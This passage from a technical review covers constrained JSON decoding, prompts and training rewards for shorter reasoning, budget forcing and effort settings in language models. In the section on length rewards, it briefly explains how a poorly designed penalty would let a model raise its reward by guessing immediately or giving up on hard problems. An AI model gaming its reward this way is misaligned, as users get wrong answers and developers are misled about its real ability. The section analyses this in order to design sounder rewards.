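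*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that switches only once from free to constrained output. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the token that ends a reply. The software then makes it write a JSON object with one field, "final_answer", and generation ends. This adds 10 to 20 tokens per question and takes about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds longer than free text.

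A badly chosen trigger can cut the reasoning short. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.8% when a larger model extracted its answers from free text, but 59.0% with the trigger method. The model sometimes wrote an opening brace in the middle of a calculation, and the software immediately forced it to give the final answer. Outputs from the trigger method were shorter on average than free text, which fits this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only the end-of-reply token as the trigger. A model that gets stuck repeating itself would never write that token, so they also recommend limiting the length of the free text.

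### Drafting freely, then masking

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe a form of two-pass generation that they call draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the final output under a mask, with the question and the draft in its context. Reddy and colleagues also offer an explanation of why this should help.

Let α be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. They measure how far the mask moves the model from its own preferences at one step by

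$$\log \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a model is about to begin "The answer is 14" and assigns an opening brace a probability of 1%. Forcing the brace carries a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6. If the model has already stated the answer in a draft, it may assign the brace a probability of 90%, which reduces the penalty to about 0.1. These penalties add up over the whole output.

The formula measures how far the output is from what the model would have written with no format, not how much the format damages the answer. When the grammar allows only a brace, the mask leaves just one option, so it can't favour a wrong answer at that step. Any harm has to come later, when the model continues from a beginning to which it assigned a low probability. The accuracy results are therefore better evidence for the method than the formula is.

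These figures count only outputs that were both correct and valid:

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft then mask | MATH-500, mask only | MATH-500, draft then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2% | 84.5% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
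| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The schema had a list of steps before the answer, so the models in the mask-only condition could also reason before answering. On GSM8K, the draft helped the two smallest models most, but even the 14-billion-parameter model gained 9 points. Because the comparison doesn't include free-form accuracy or a second pass without a mask, it can't show how much of the format tax the method recovers or whether the mask in the second pass affects accuracy.

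Reddy and colleagues tested whether extra computation could explain the gain. They had the models generate 13 masked outputs per question and took the most common answer. This improved accuracy less than writing one draft before a single masked output. Averaged over the six models, GSM8K accuracy was 64% with one masked output, 73% with the most common of 13, and 78% with a draft and one masked output. On MATH-500, the figures were 29%, 37% and 42%.

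A smaller model can also handle the second step. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote drafts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pair scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for the 14-billion-parameter model under a mask alone.

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) separates solving the task from formatting the output, without using a draft. The main model only has to solve the task. A separate module estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to a valid output, which ordinary masking does not do, and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. The paper reports consistent gains over both prompting and ordinary structured generation on tasks that include mathematical reasoning.

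### When the conversion changes the answer

Whenever a method has the model state its answer twice, the second answer may not match the first. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model's reasoning ended with "$52,500" but its JSON field contained "52", probably because the field's pattern didn't allow a comma. In another, the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was 0 but put 30 in the field. The reasoning was already wrong in both cases, so neither mismatch changed the score. Nguyen and colleagues didn't have the staff to count how often this happens.

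Conversion can also greatly reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues used two passes to put Qwen3-8B's ZebraLogic answers into LaTeX. When the second prompt contained a formal grammar but no examples, accuracy was 36 points lower than in free form. With examples in the prompt, it was 3 to 5 points higher than in free form. Developers who use two-pass generation should therefore test the second prompt separately by checking whether the converted answers match the originals.

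A converter can also raise scores. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers from the other models' free text. Nguyen and colleagues found the right answer in 46.8% of Llama 3 8B's raw replies on Last Letter, but the reported accuracy was 70.1%. The model often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and Claude sometimes removed them. Some of the free-form baseline's advantage over JSON on that task may therefore have come from the converter.

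The opposite happened on the medical cases, which produced Nguyen and colleagues' headline gain of 27 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 22.9% with Claude as the converter and 50.1% with the trigger method. Claude had sometimes wrapped the diagnosis in a conversational sentence that the scorer couldn't parse. For Llama, the reported accuracy was 12% with Claude and 30% with the trigger method, but the correct diagnosis appeared in 49.1% of Claude's outputs, so Claude may have been the better converter there. The 49.1% could be too high, since it would include outputs that named several diagnoses. Even so, the headline gain mostly reflects how well answers were extracted from text, which makes it more likely that JSON's apparent advantage on these cases in the 2024 paper was partly a scoring effect.

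## Asking for shorter reasoning

A length limit has to remove some of a model's reasoning, whereas a JSON schema can leave all of it in place. Developers want shorter reasoning because every token costs money and adds to the time users wait. The simplest way to get it is to ask in the prompt, for example with "be concise", a word limit or a token budget ("use less than 50 tokens"). In most experiments with large models, such requests cut the number of tokens by 20% to 80% and lowered accuracy by about 5 points or less. Accuracy sometimes fell far more with small models or on hard questions. Most of the models in these experiments didn't write a reasoning trace, so the results only partly apply to current reasoning models.

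### One problem at four lengths

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for the total hours of Peyton's activities in a week. Monday's yoga class lasts one hour, and Tuesday's cooking class takes nine times that. Wednesday's cheese tasting lasts half an hour, Thursday's museum tour takes half the time of the cooking class, and Friday's errands take two hours.

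| Instruction | Tokens written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 15 | 12.5 (wrong) |
| Think step by step | 258 | 17 |
| Think step by step in less than 50 tokens | 86 | 17 |
| Think step by step in less than 10 tokens | 157 | 17 |

In the 258-token solution, the model restated each day's activity, worked out how long it took and wrote a total for the day. It then listed all five totals again and added them. As terse notes, the same solution is

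$$9 \times 1 = 9, \qquad 9 \div 2 = 4.5, \qquad 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17,$$

which comes to roughly 40 tokens. The notes keep every intermediate result and drop only the repetition.

The model overshot both budgets, and it wrote almost twice as much for the 10-token budget as for the 50-token one. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o-mini and Yi-Lightning on college-level maths problems. As they lowered the budget, the outputs got shorter and then longer again. They think a model that can't meet a budget ignores it and goes back to its usual style. A developer who sets a very tight budget should therefore check how many tokens the model uses.

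Their remedy is to have the model estimate how many tokens a question needs, then put that number in the prompt as the budget. Averaged over six sets of maths questions, this cut GPT-4o-mini's output from 461 tokens to 149 and lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy rose by 3 points on GSM8K but fell by 8 on the college-level problems.

### From "be concise" to five-word steps

Two papers from January 2024 seemed to disagree about whether shortening the reasoning lowers accuracy. *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. The other added "Be concise" and shortened the example. The concise prompt cut output length by about half without significantly changing either model's overall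 accuracy.

On the two maths tests, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69%. Renze and Guven don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. GPT-4 had no significant loss on any subject, but it got so many questions right that a small loss would have been hard to detect, especially with a statistical test that didn't compare the answers question by question.

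*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) reported the opposite effect. Accuracy rose considerably on several datasets when the reasoning steps in the prompt's worked examples were lengthened without adding new information. Simple tasks needed fewer steps than complex ones. The two results are compatible if the longer examples got models to do more work rather than just use more words. According to a later critique, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026), some of the added steps were instructions to reread the question or verify the work.

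*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known prompt for terse reasoning. The prompt tells the model to think step by step but write at most five words per step, and it includes examples the researchers wrote by hand. In one example, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. The reasoning is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The rule limits the length of each step but not the number of steps, so a long problem can still produce a long chain. The backwards solution to the swap puzzle was also short because each step was short, with one digit per swap.

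These are the GSM8K results, with average output lengths in brackets:

| Model | Examples in the prompt? | Answer only | Full steps | Five-word steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 53.3% (1) | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 64.6% (1) | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| GPT-4o | No | 56.9% (2) | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 61.9% (5) | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) |

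Xu and colleagues summarise the method as matching or beating ordinary chain of thought, which is fair for some of their tasks but not for GSM8K. On questions about sports, Claude's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3% while its output shrank from 189 tokens to 14. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after four people each either flip it or leave it, both models scored 100% in either style. On GSM8K, both models lost more than 4 points even with examples, nearly doubling their error rates.

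Without examples, Claude scored barely higher with terse steps than with no steps at all. It scored 26 points lower than it did with examples, even though it wrote more tokens (74 against 40), so length alone can't explain the drop. The examples presumably showed the model which results to write down, but the scorer may also have missed some answers when there were no examples.

Models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer lost more accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70.7% with full steps to 52.5% with terse ones, and a 2.3-billion-parameter model made by Zoom fell from 77.7% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models see little terse reasoning during training and that further training on it would close much of the gap, but they didn't test this.

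### A minimum for each question

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts on five models and three sets of 500 maths questions. Some prompts set limits on words, letters, tokens or steps, and others changed the writing style. On one of the sets, MMLU-Pro Math, a selection of the prompts gave these accuracies, with average tokens in brackets:

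| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42% (9) | 32% (6) | 48% (7) |
| Think step by step | 81% (585) | 75% (506) | 81% (324) |
| Be concise | 80% (415) | 75% (418) | 78% (227) |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% (221) | 69% (189) | 77% (130) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% (189) | 61% (119) | 77% (172) |
| Use only bullet points | 75% (185) | 63% (128) | 76% (167) |
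| Abbreviate words | 74% (275) | 57% (259) | 77% (220) |

GPT-4o could use about two thirds fewer tokens and lose only 2 points of accuracy. When Lee, Che and Peng plotted accuracy against average length, most of the 31 prompts fell close to a single curve that rises steeply and then flattens. They conclude that length matters far more than how the model writes.

The conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude better than weaker models. GPT-4o-mini scored 12 points lower with abbreviated words than with equations, even though it wrote more tokens. Abbreviating is a poor way to save tokens because a common word is often a single token, while a made-up spelling such as "slvng" probably takes several.

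To explain the curve, Lee, Che and Peng propose that each question has a token complexity, which is the smallest number of tokens with which a given model can solve it. If $t$ is the length of the model's output and $\tau_i$ is the token complexity of question *i*, their hypothesis is

$$\text{question } i \text{ is answered correctly} \iff t \ge \tau_i.$$

On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, under all but two of the 31 prompts. Across all models and question sets, the best length threshold for each question correctly classified between 90% and 97% of answers as right or wrong.

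That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results it was used to classify. If a model gets a question right under 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold of zero already classifies 90% of the results correctly. The hypothesis is still plausible. It agrees with the theory that some problems need a minimum number of written steps, and the large drop in accuracy for answer-only prompts shows that many questions need at least some written reasoning.

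If the hypothesis is roughly right, the average loss in accuracy when every question has the same word limit depends mostly on how many questions in the test need more words than that limit allows.

Lee, Che and Peng also used the thresholds to estimate how much reasoning could be shortened without losing accuracy. On MATH-500, GPT-4o wrote 635 tokens by default and 505 when told to be concise, but the estimated minimum averaged 172. This estimate is probably too low, because a question answered by a lucky guess appears to need almost no reasoning. To reach the minimum, a model would also have to know in advance how many tokens each question needs. Han and colleagues' token-estimation method did slightly worse here than telling GPT-4o to ignore grammar.

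One strategy did come close to the estimated limit. The model first answered without writing out any reasoning, then reasoned at length only if a checker found that answer wrong. The experiment assumed a perfect checker, which few developers have.

### Why short reasoning is more often right

Short reasoning traces end in correct answers more often than long ones. Models already write less on easy questions, so this pattern doesn't show that shortening the reasoning improves it. Lee, Che and Peng found that GPT-4o's outputs were shorter on questions it could answer without any working, even when the prompt set the same word limit for every question. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) reports that reasoning models that process images as well as text also write longer reasoning on questions where their accuracy is lower.

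Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right in 500 tokens and 40% of hard ones right in 5,000. Its short traces are then right far more often than its long ones because they come from easier questions, and cutting the long traces to 500 tokens would not change the difficulty of the hard questions.

Sampling the same question several times removes this problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this with reasoning models. On maths benchmarks, the answer with the shortest trace was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a randomly chosen one. Across all the benchmarks, the answer with the longest trace was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a randomly chosen one.

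This is good evidence that a developer who can run several attempts should prefer the short ones, but much weaker evidence for asking a model to be brief. An early mistake often makes an attempt longer because the model runs into a contradiction, backtracks and tries something else, and stopping it sooner wouldn't undo the mistake.

Wang and Reid separated wording from strategy. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and looked for pairs of outputs that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. On MATH-500, the longer output's accuracy relative to the shorter one was:

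| Models | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Thirteen other reasoning models | −0.5 points | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Five models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.3 |

For most reasoning models, the apparent penalty for length nearly disappeared in pairs matched by plan. In Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but the penalty shrank to about zero in the matched pairs. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results for the reasoning models.

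Wang and Reid also compared the extra text in longer outputs that succeeded and longer outputs that failed. Restating and elaborating made no difference, but checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common in the successful outputs. Asking for brevity should therefore be fairly safe if the model cuts repetition, and riskier if it cuts checks. The matched pairs can't show which it would cut, because the models weren't asked to be brief. Such a request might also change the plan, which the comparison holds fixed.

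### The inverted U

Several studies have found that as reasoning gets longer, accuracy first rises and then falls. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this pattern in reasoning models, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports it across ten tasks. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of why it might happen.

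Researchers trained small transformers to add lists of numbers and controlled how many additions the models did in each step. For example, the sum 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 contains six additions, which a model can do in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The researchers set the number of steps, so a tendency to write more on hard problems can't explain the decline.

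Their model of this has two sources of error. In each step, the transformer has to pick out the right part of the problem and then compute it correctly. More steps make each computation easier but create more chances to pick out the wrong part. With *N* steps and *T* additions, accuracy is

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N.$$

*M* is the model's capability, *C* sets how quickly the first kind of error grows with the size of the problem, and *α* is a constant. Suppose that *α* is 1 and *T/C* is 0.02, so each step has a 2% chance of starting from the wrong sub-problem. With *T/M* equal to 0.5 for a weak model and 0.1 for a strong one, the formula gives:

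| Steps | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 88% |
| 2 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 54% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 74% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% |

The weak model does best with about three steps and the strong one with a single step. In general, the formula predicts that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model capability. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the prediction about capability from a different theory.

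The decline depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 2% risk stays the same however small the steps become. If the risk vanished, the predicted accuracy would keep rising with more steps. The second is that the model never corrects a mistake, so one bad step ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues don't model backtracking or checking separately, and reasoning models do both, so the formula probably describes them least well.

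Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on the hardest MATH problems, generating 60 solutions of varied length per question. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was most accurate with 14 steps, and the 72-billion-parameter model with 4. The largest model's accuracy was up to 40 points higher at its best length than at its longest. These figures come from only 30 questions per model, and picking the best length after seeing the scores inflates its advantage. The longest solutions may also include many attempts that had already gone wrong. The trend with model size is plausible, but 40 points is not a good estimate of how much asking for shorter reasoning would improve accuracy.

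### Tasks where more reasoning misleads the model

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning would reduce accuracy. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They either asked for a particular amount of reasoning in the prompt, or let the model choose, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. With both methods, Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little reasoning and 85% to 90% with a lot. In its longer traces, it often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

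With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 had the sharpest drop in accuracy, from about 70% on its shortest natural traces, where the model chose its own reasoning length, to 30% on its longest. Its accuracy showed no such drop when the prompt set the amount of reasoning. On logic puzzles, accuracy also declined more clearly with natural length than with requested length. Gema and colleagues infer that models overthink more when they choose their own length. Another explanation is that the longest natural traces come disproportionately from problems the model was already failing to solve. The results for requested lengths are therefore the better guide to the effect of a length instruction.

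In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including the habits and grades of a few other students in the prompt largely fixed this. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. Longer reasoning seems to hurt accuracy mainly when the model's first idea is right and the prompt contains plausible material that leads away from it.

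*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from brevity. Telling large models to answer maths problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under 10 raised their accuracy by 26 points. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. If a model does badly on some problems under one prompt, almost any change of prompt is likely to improve its average on them, because there is more room to go up than down.

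Even if the gain is real, 26 points on 7.7% of the problems adds only 2 points overall. Hakim didn't measure how the word limit affected the other 92.3%. On a set of reading questions that require combining several sentences, the limit didn't narrow the gap between large and small models.

### What carries over to reasoning models

The results for "be concise" and five-word steps, the token-complexity estimates, and Hakim's findings all come from models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did all their reasoning in the visible output. A reasoning model given the same instruction can shorten its visible output and still reason at length in its trace.

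Han and colleagues included one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in their test on college-level maths:

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Estimated token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% (5 tokens) | 78.0% (676) | 70.0% (260) |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% (5) | 84.0% (602) | 80.0% (182) |
| o3-mini | 96.0% (602) | 97.3% (1,164) | 96.7% (678) |

When told to give only the answer, o3-mini still used 602 tokens, presumably because it reasoned in its trace, and its accuracy barely fell. The token budget cut its output by 42%. The percentages fit a test of 150 questions, in which case o3-mini got only one more question wrong with the budget. That is encouraging, but the test was too easy for o3-mini, so the result reveals little about problems near the limit of its ability.

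Prompts also seem to control the length of a trace only weakly. In experiments by Gema and colleagues, reasoning models wrote more when the prompt asked for more, but requested and actual length were only modestly correlated. Word limits on the trace work even less well, since models usually break them.

Newer models probably also need some minimum amount of written work to answer a question, because this need follows from how transformers compute. But the minimum falls as models improve. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% and 97%, but Lee, Che and Peng estimated that Haiku needed an average of 42 tokens per question and Sonnet only 18. A word limit that hurt a 2024 model may therefore not hurt a current one on the same questions, but developers who kept the old limit would need to retest it on the harder questions they now give the model.

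## Enforcing length: cut-offs and training for brevity

Reasoning models often don't follow length requests in the prompt, so developers who need short traces have to enforce them. They can stop the model at a token limit, close its trace early and prompt it for an answer, or train it with rewards that favour short reasoning. At tight token budgets, training preserves much more accuracy than cutting the model off, though it still lowers accuracy somewhat, mostly on hard problems.

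### Stopping the model early

The simplest control is truncation, which stops generation at a fixed number of tokens. If the model is still writing its reasoning trace at that point, the user gets no answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ThinkPrune* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, wrote an average of 15,484 tokens per AIME problem. A 2,000-token limit would probably leave most of those attempts without an answer.

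Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, gets an answer out of an unfinished trace:

1. The model writes its trace as usual while the software counts tokens.
2. At the limit, the software adds the marker that ends the trace, and optionally the words "Final Answer:".
3. The model continues from there and gives the best answer it can.

Budget forcing should do at least as well as truncation at the same limit, because a forced guess is sometimes right and truncation can leave no answer at all. But budget forcing can still lower accuracy a lot. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens spent 453 of them interpreting the problem and reached the limit before it found the mistake in its first attempt.

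The method can also lengthen a trace. If the model generates the end marker too soon, the software blocks it and adds the word "Wait". In one case the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three. Lengthening traces raised the accuracy of Muennighoff and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more questions out of 30. The gains levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy in mid-sized models first rose and then fell as "Wait" prompts lengthened the trace. It attributes much of the early gain to more varied answers rather than better reasoning.

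### Rewards for short answers

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Adding a length term to the score changes which answers are above average.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." to each training question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. If $n$ is the length of the output, the reward for hitting an exact length is

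$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.0003. The reward for staying under a maximum is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where "clip" raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1.

Hou and colleagues used a simpler rule. An output scores 1 if a correct answer appears within the first *L* tokens and 0 otherwise, so training applies the same cut-off that truncation would. With a target or limit of 1,000 tokens, and 0.0003 for $\alpha$ in both L1 formulas, three possible answers score as follows:

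| Answer | L1, exact length | L1, maximum length | ThinkPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 900 tokens | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.21 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules score the shorter correct answer above the longer one, and none gives the short wrong answer the highest score. This is essential because guessing immediately would otherwise be the easiest way to raise the reward, and training would teach the model to do that.

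Under the maximum-length formula, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, because a wrong answer always scores 0 and a correct one never scores less. Under the exact-length formula it can, but only if the correct answer misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens. The correct answer then scores below 0, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0.

Even with a safe ranking, a length reward can discourage correct answers. If the three answers in the table were the whole sample, they would average 0.24 under the maximum-length formula. The correct 2,000-token answer scores 0.20, which is below that average, so training would make it less likely.

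Hard problems make this worse. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward that gives a correct answer 1 minus a fixed amount per token and a wrong answer 0, and reports that combining correctness and length this way often lowers performance. At 0.0003 per token, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens scores −0.5, so a model scores higher by giving up at once. *PACE* (2026) derives the general condition that the penalty per token must be less than 1 divided by the number of tokens the problem needs, or below 0.0002 for the 5,000-token problem. But a penalty that small takes less than 0.04 off a 200-token answer, so it does little to shorten answers to easy problems.

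The remedy in *PACE* is to make the penalty depend on how often the model solves the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does this by multiplying the penalty on correct answers by the solve rate raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a problem the model solves 10% of the time carries one ninth the penalty of one it solves 90% of the time.

### Trained models against cut-off models

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on maths problems with their length rewards. At both 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing. The maximum-length version matched a version of DeepScaleR trained without length instructions, and the exact-length version scored about 1 point lower.

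Both comparisons slightly favor the method. The version without length instructions had trained with a 4,000-token limit, so it was an easier baseline than the original model with its 24,000-token limit. Budget forcing ran on the original model, which had never been trained to write short traces. Some of the 20 to 25 points may therefore come from further training on short outputs in general rather than from these particular rewards.

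Hou and colleagues trained three models with their cut-off rule, using either a fixed limit or one that fell in stages. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems, with average output length in tokens in brackets. During testing, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Limit of 4,000 | Limit of 2,000 | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
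| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% (10,355) | 58.2% (5,232) | 56.9% (4,650) | 57.4% (3,574) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% (5,914) | 64.0% (4,037) | 61.7% (3,429) | 63.2% (3,370) |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% (8,763) | 83.5% (5,300) | 82.7% (4,824) | 82.4% (4,494) |

The first model used about a third of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, but the gain from training probably hid a loss from brevity. The model had never had reinforcement learning before, and such training usually raises accuracy by itself. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning with much longer limits, starts at 65.7%. The two models that had already had reinforcement learning lost 2.5 and 3.2 points with the staged limit. The procedure also allowed some loss, because Hou and colleagues chose the version with the shortest outputs among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

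A model that learns from truncated outputs doesn't need to restate the problem or try every approach before it commits to one. In the example with the 2,000-token budget, the trained model spent 166 tokens on understanding the problem instead of 453, and finished within the budget. Likewise, in the swap puzzle, a model stopped halfway through the full table of boxes has to do the last three swaps in a single pass, while the six-digit record would have fitted in the same space.

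Hou and colleagues also applied budget forcing to the models they had trained. On MATH-500, the trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B used half as many reasoning tokens as the original and was about as accurate.

But training doesn't guarantee a short output, so a developer who needs a firm limit still has to cut the output off. After the staged training, the three models still averaged between 5,301 and 7,631 tokens on AIME, above the final limit of 2,000. A likely reason is that when every attempt at a hard problem runs over the limit, they all score 0 and training has nothing to reinforce.

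### Skipping the trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, replaced the whole trace with a ready-made sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and let the model continue. The model lost the exploration and backtracking, but it could still work through calculations because it wrote a step-by-step solution in its visible output.

Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When budget forcing limited it to 700 tokens per question on problems from AMC, another American maths competition, it scored 51.3% without a trace and 28.9% with one. This is because a trace has often not reached an answer after 700 tokens, while a direct solution may be nearly finished. With around 3,500 tokens, single answers were more accurate with a trace. Without a limit, skipping the trace cut token use by a factor of 2 to 5. It lowered accuracy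 on most of the maths and coding tests but not on two sets of formal proofs.

A model can use the saved tokens to generate several answers in parallel. On the proof tasks, where software can check each attempt, parallel answers without traces matched the accuracy of a single answer with a full trace, with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. Ma and colleagues measured waiting time by the longest output.

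Most tasks have no such checker. For these, the researchers combined the answers by a vote that gave more weight to answers the model was confident in:

| Test | Tokens per answer | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.5% | 85.0% |

These gaps amount to one question on each AIME test and three on AMC, so they are weak evidence for skipping the trace. On a larger set of olympiad problems, voting without traces scored 55.8%, against 54.1% for a single answer with an unlimited trace, and took a ninth of the time. But this compares many answers with one, so it is clearer evidence of saved time than of saved tokens. The approach did worse on coding, where voting on programs is difficult and skipping the trace hardly shortened the output.

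Voting also changes how long each trace should be. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several models trained with different length controls and found that the accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length in both maths and coding. The most common answer, however, was correct more often as length increased, even though the individual answers varied more. A developer with enough compute to vote over many long traces may therefore want longer reasoning than one who takes the first answer.

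### Effort settings

Many commercial reasoning models now come with an effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, explains how one of them works. The system prompt includes a line with an effort number from 1 to 100. During training, the model answers each question at several effort levels, and each answer competes only with others at the same level. The length term in the reward is

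$$r_{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau},$$

where $b$ is the effort number, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length. The function $k(b)$ acts as a price per token. Raising the effort by $\tau$ cuts the price to 37% of what it was. The cap $C_{\max}$ limits the total deduction, so if it is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, a short wrong answer can't beat a long correct one.

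The model maximizes this reward by stopping when another token would raise its chance of being right by less than the penalty for that token. On an easy problem, it reaches that point early whatever the size of the penalty. On a hard problem, extra tokens may keep helping for a long time, and a high penalty makes the model stop while they would still help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design, with an effort input and a penalty proportional to length.

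DeepSeek's report gives these results for the lowest and highest effort it tested:

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning tests, average | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex 2025 (very hard maths, one of the eight) | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The highest effort setting used about 2.5 times as many tokens. More than half of the average gain on the eight reasoning tests came from MathArena Apex. The gain was 1.3 points on GPQA and 2.6 points on a set of coding problems. Effort settings of 60 to 80 reached most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens. The public service offers settings of 50, 75 and 100, labelled low, high and max.

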